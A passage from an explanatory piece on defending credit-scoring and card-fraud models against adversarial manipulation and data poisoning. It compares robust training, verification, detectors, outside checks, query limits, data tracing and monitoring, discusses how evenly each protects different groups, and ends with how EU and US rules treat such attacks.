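Robust training makes attacks harder on average, while verification shows whether an attack on a particular record is possible. For a single tree, a lender can calculate the smallest change that would take the applicant to the end of each path. An ensemble is harder to verify because the paths interact. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a method that quickly finds a size below which no change can alter the decision. It was hundreds of times faster than the exact method and gave close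 limits even for ensembles of hundreds of deep trees. The lender can stop it early and still have a valid, if more cautious, guarantee. The method is well suited to attacks on chosen records, where an average across all applicants reveals little.

### Feedzai's fraud detector

Melo and colleagues, working with the fraud-detection company Feedzai, trained a gradient-boosting model on online card payments with about 250 calculated features, such as a card's total spending in the last hour. Changing these features directly could produce a history that no sequence of payments would create, so the team changed the raw payment and recalculated everything that depended on it.

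Some updates are simple arithmetic. If a card's hourly total is 1,200 and the fraudster cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. The effect of changing a payment's time is harder to calculate, because different earlier payments then fall within the hour. For busy merchants, the team looked up the average total at the new time. For cards with few payments, it trained models to predict the new values and dropped the features that these models predicted badly.

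The attacker could change the amount, time, location, network or card. Each change used up a number of points, set with the help of interviews with fraud experts, and all changes together could use at most 100. Faking a location used 4 points, and switching to a completely different card used 49. The training loop attacked 5% of the fraudulent payments, updated the model and then attacked again.

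Adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Performance here means the area under the part of the ROC curve where the model blocks at most 1% of legitimate payments. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing. Adversarial training lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. A model trained against cheap changes resisted them better than models trained against expensive ones, so preparing for the worst attack isn't always the best choice.

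The Lending Club study of adversarial training attacked only defaulters, and its models performed better under attack than without it. Melo's team also altered only one class, but generated new attacks against each updated model. The attacker always chose changes that lowered the fraud score, so performance under attack couldn't exceed performance on unaltered payments. The simulated attacker could see the model's scores but not its internals, and the team left testing against an attacker who could see both for later. The training doesn't protect cardholders against someone making their legitimate payments look fraudulent.

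### Switching models when a record looks suspicious

Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining to defend*, tried to protect a peer-to-peer lending system without making scores less accurate for honest applicants. The system uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each fact contributed to a score, to detect altered applications. It sends those to an adversarially trained neural network and the rest to a more accurate ordinary one. AUC on unaltered applications was 0.054 higher than with adversarial training alone, and robustness under attack was the same.

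That is a large gain for credit scoring, but a detector gives the attacker a new target. Someone who knows about the switch can look for a record that fools the ordinary model and also has normal SHAP values, so that it is never sent to the robust model. The equal robustness is convincing only if it holds against attacks designed for the whole system, including the switch. Zhang and Evans point out that new attacks have repeatedly beaten defences that had withstood earlier ones. The switch could also send honest people with unusual finances to the less accurate model.

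### Controls outside the model

If the lender gets Cal's income from his employer or bank, Cal can change only his utilisation. He then has to lower it by more than 0.13 instead of changing both facts by just over 0.08, and Dee's guarantee grows from 0.42 to 0.70. If the lender also verifies card balances, neither can get a loan by misreporting these facts. These checks require no retraining and don't reduce accuracy. But they don't catch genuine changes in behaviour, like those in the Kenyan experiment, or a criminal using the identity of someone with good credit. They also fail if the person doing the checking is corrupt, as the Colombian officials were. A lender that verifies only facts in the applicant's favour, such as a high income, will miss a false debt that someone else has added to the applicant's file.

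Limits on queries hinder attackers who learn from the lender's answers. Ten queries can narrow the range in which the cut-off lies about a thousandfold, but three can narrow it only eightfold. Melo notes that real fraudsters can make only a limited number of attempts before the system flags them as suspicious. A limit for each applicant is much weaker against a ring with a hundred stolen identities, so the lender also has to look for shared devices, addresses and patterns. Query limits do nothing against someone who already knows the formula or works on a substitute model.

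Poisoning needs different controls, because outside checks on Cal's truthful application will find nothing wrong. If the lender records where each training row and label came from, it can retrain without one source and see whose decisions change. In the earlier example, nine false records lowered the default rate in Cal's group to 49%. If all nine came from the same purchased file, leaving it out would restore the rate to 60% and reverse his approval. Such records proved useful in the Colombian data, where the name of the supervisor and clerk linked 45,000 identical interviews. TRIM, which drops records that fit the model badly, works better against attacks on general accuracy than against attacks on a small group. Neither method reliably catches an attacker who takes out real loans and repays them.

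Monitoring can reveal attacks that the other controls miss, but only if the lender counts false approvals and false rejections separately, for each group. To count false rejections, it has to approve some applicants it would normally refuse. About 44 in 100 applicants just above the example cut-off would repay. If an attack had pushed enough good borrowers above the cut-off to raise that to 60, a random sample of 100 loans would probably show it, since without an attack 60 or more would repay in only about one sample in 1,000. At the example's prices, a sample taken when there is no attack would cost the lender 236 times its profit on a good loan, and the result would take months. A sample is also very unlikely to include the one person whom a chosen-record attack got refused.

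| Defence | Hinders | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided training or guarantee | Small changes that seek approval | Attacks that seek rejection; large lies; poisoning |
| Monotonic model | Changes that exploit quirks in the score | Lies in the direction the score rewards; poisoning |
| Robust trees | Changes within the assumed budgets | Larger changes; poisoning |
| Feedzai's training | Disguised fraud | Legitimate payments made to look fraudulent; poisoning |
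| SHAP-based switch | Altered records that the detector recognises | Records designed to pass the detector; poisoning |
| Outside checks | False facts | Real changes in behaviour; stolen identities; poisoning with real loans |
| Query limits | Repeated trial and error | Known formulas; substitute models; most poisoning |
| Tracing training data | Poisoning from an identifiable source | All test-time attacks |
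| Monitoring by direction and group | General and group attacks, after a delay | Attacks on one person |

### Does everyone get the same protection?

The defences can protect some people much better than others. In Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, an adversarially trained image classifier withstood PGD on 52% of photographs overall, but on 72% of cars and only 25% of cats. Cats were also the least protected class under three other training methods. These classes are kinds of object, not groups of people, so the size of the gap can't be applied to lending, but the results show that a class can have very little protection even when the average is much higher.

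The same thing could happen to borrowers. The linear lender's approval of the younger applicant, who differs from Ana only in her shorter credit history, withstands only changes below 0.04, compared with 0.16 for Ana's. A defence that gives credit history more weight because it is hard to fake would put her at a further disadvantage even if nobody attacked. Outside checks can similarly disadvantage people with irregular work, who may struggle to document their true income. A lender should therefore compare how well the defence protects each group and how many good borrowers it turns away in each.

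### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with those that decide eligibility for essential public benefits. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank can have different duties for its credit model and its fraud model. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

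Article 15 of the Act will then require an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not specify an attack budget, success rate or test. It refers to unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and it is unclear whether this includes an applicant who is entitled to fill in the form but lies about his income.

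US banks have less specific guidance. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the framework they had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to the usual kinds of credit model. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

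The guidance recommends testing models before use, comparing their outputs with real outcomes and monitoring them afterwards, but its advice on these steps doesn't mention deliberate attacks.

US fair-lending rules changed in the same month. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. Since 1977, its implementing rule, Regulation B, had referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it harmed one group disproportionately, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) explains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026 and now holds that the Act creates no liability on that basis, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether courts will agree, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB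 Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out.

A poisoning attack aimed at a group can widen the gap in approval rates without the lender intending it. That gap could have been a reason to challenge the lender's model under the effects test, but it is not one under the Bureau's new reading. US lenders therefore have less legal reason to look for such attacks.

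None of these rules sets different duties for attacks that cause errors in general and attacks that change selected decisions. Article 15 divides attacks by method, the US guidance on testing doesn't address attacks, and Regulation B concerns discrimination, whatever caused the error. A lender could therefore test its model's overall accuracy under attack without checking how easily someone could get a particular applicant refused. The EU right to an explanation, which the Austrian woman relied on in her case against Dun & Bradstreet, does apply to individual decisions, but it can help a victim find a false entry only after the refusal.
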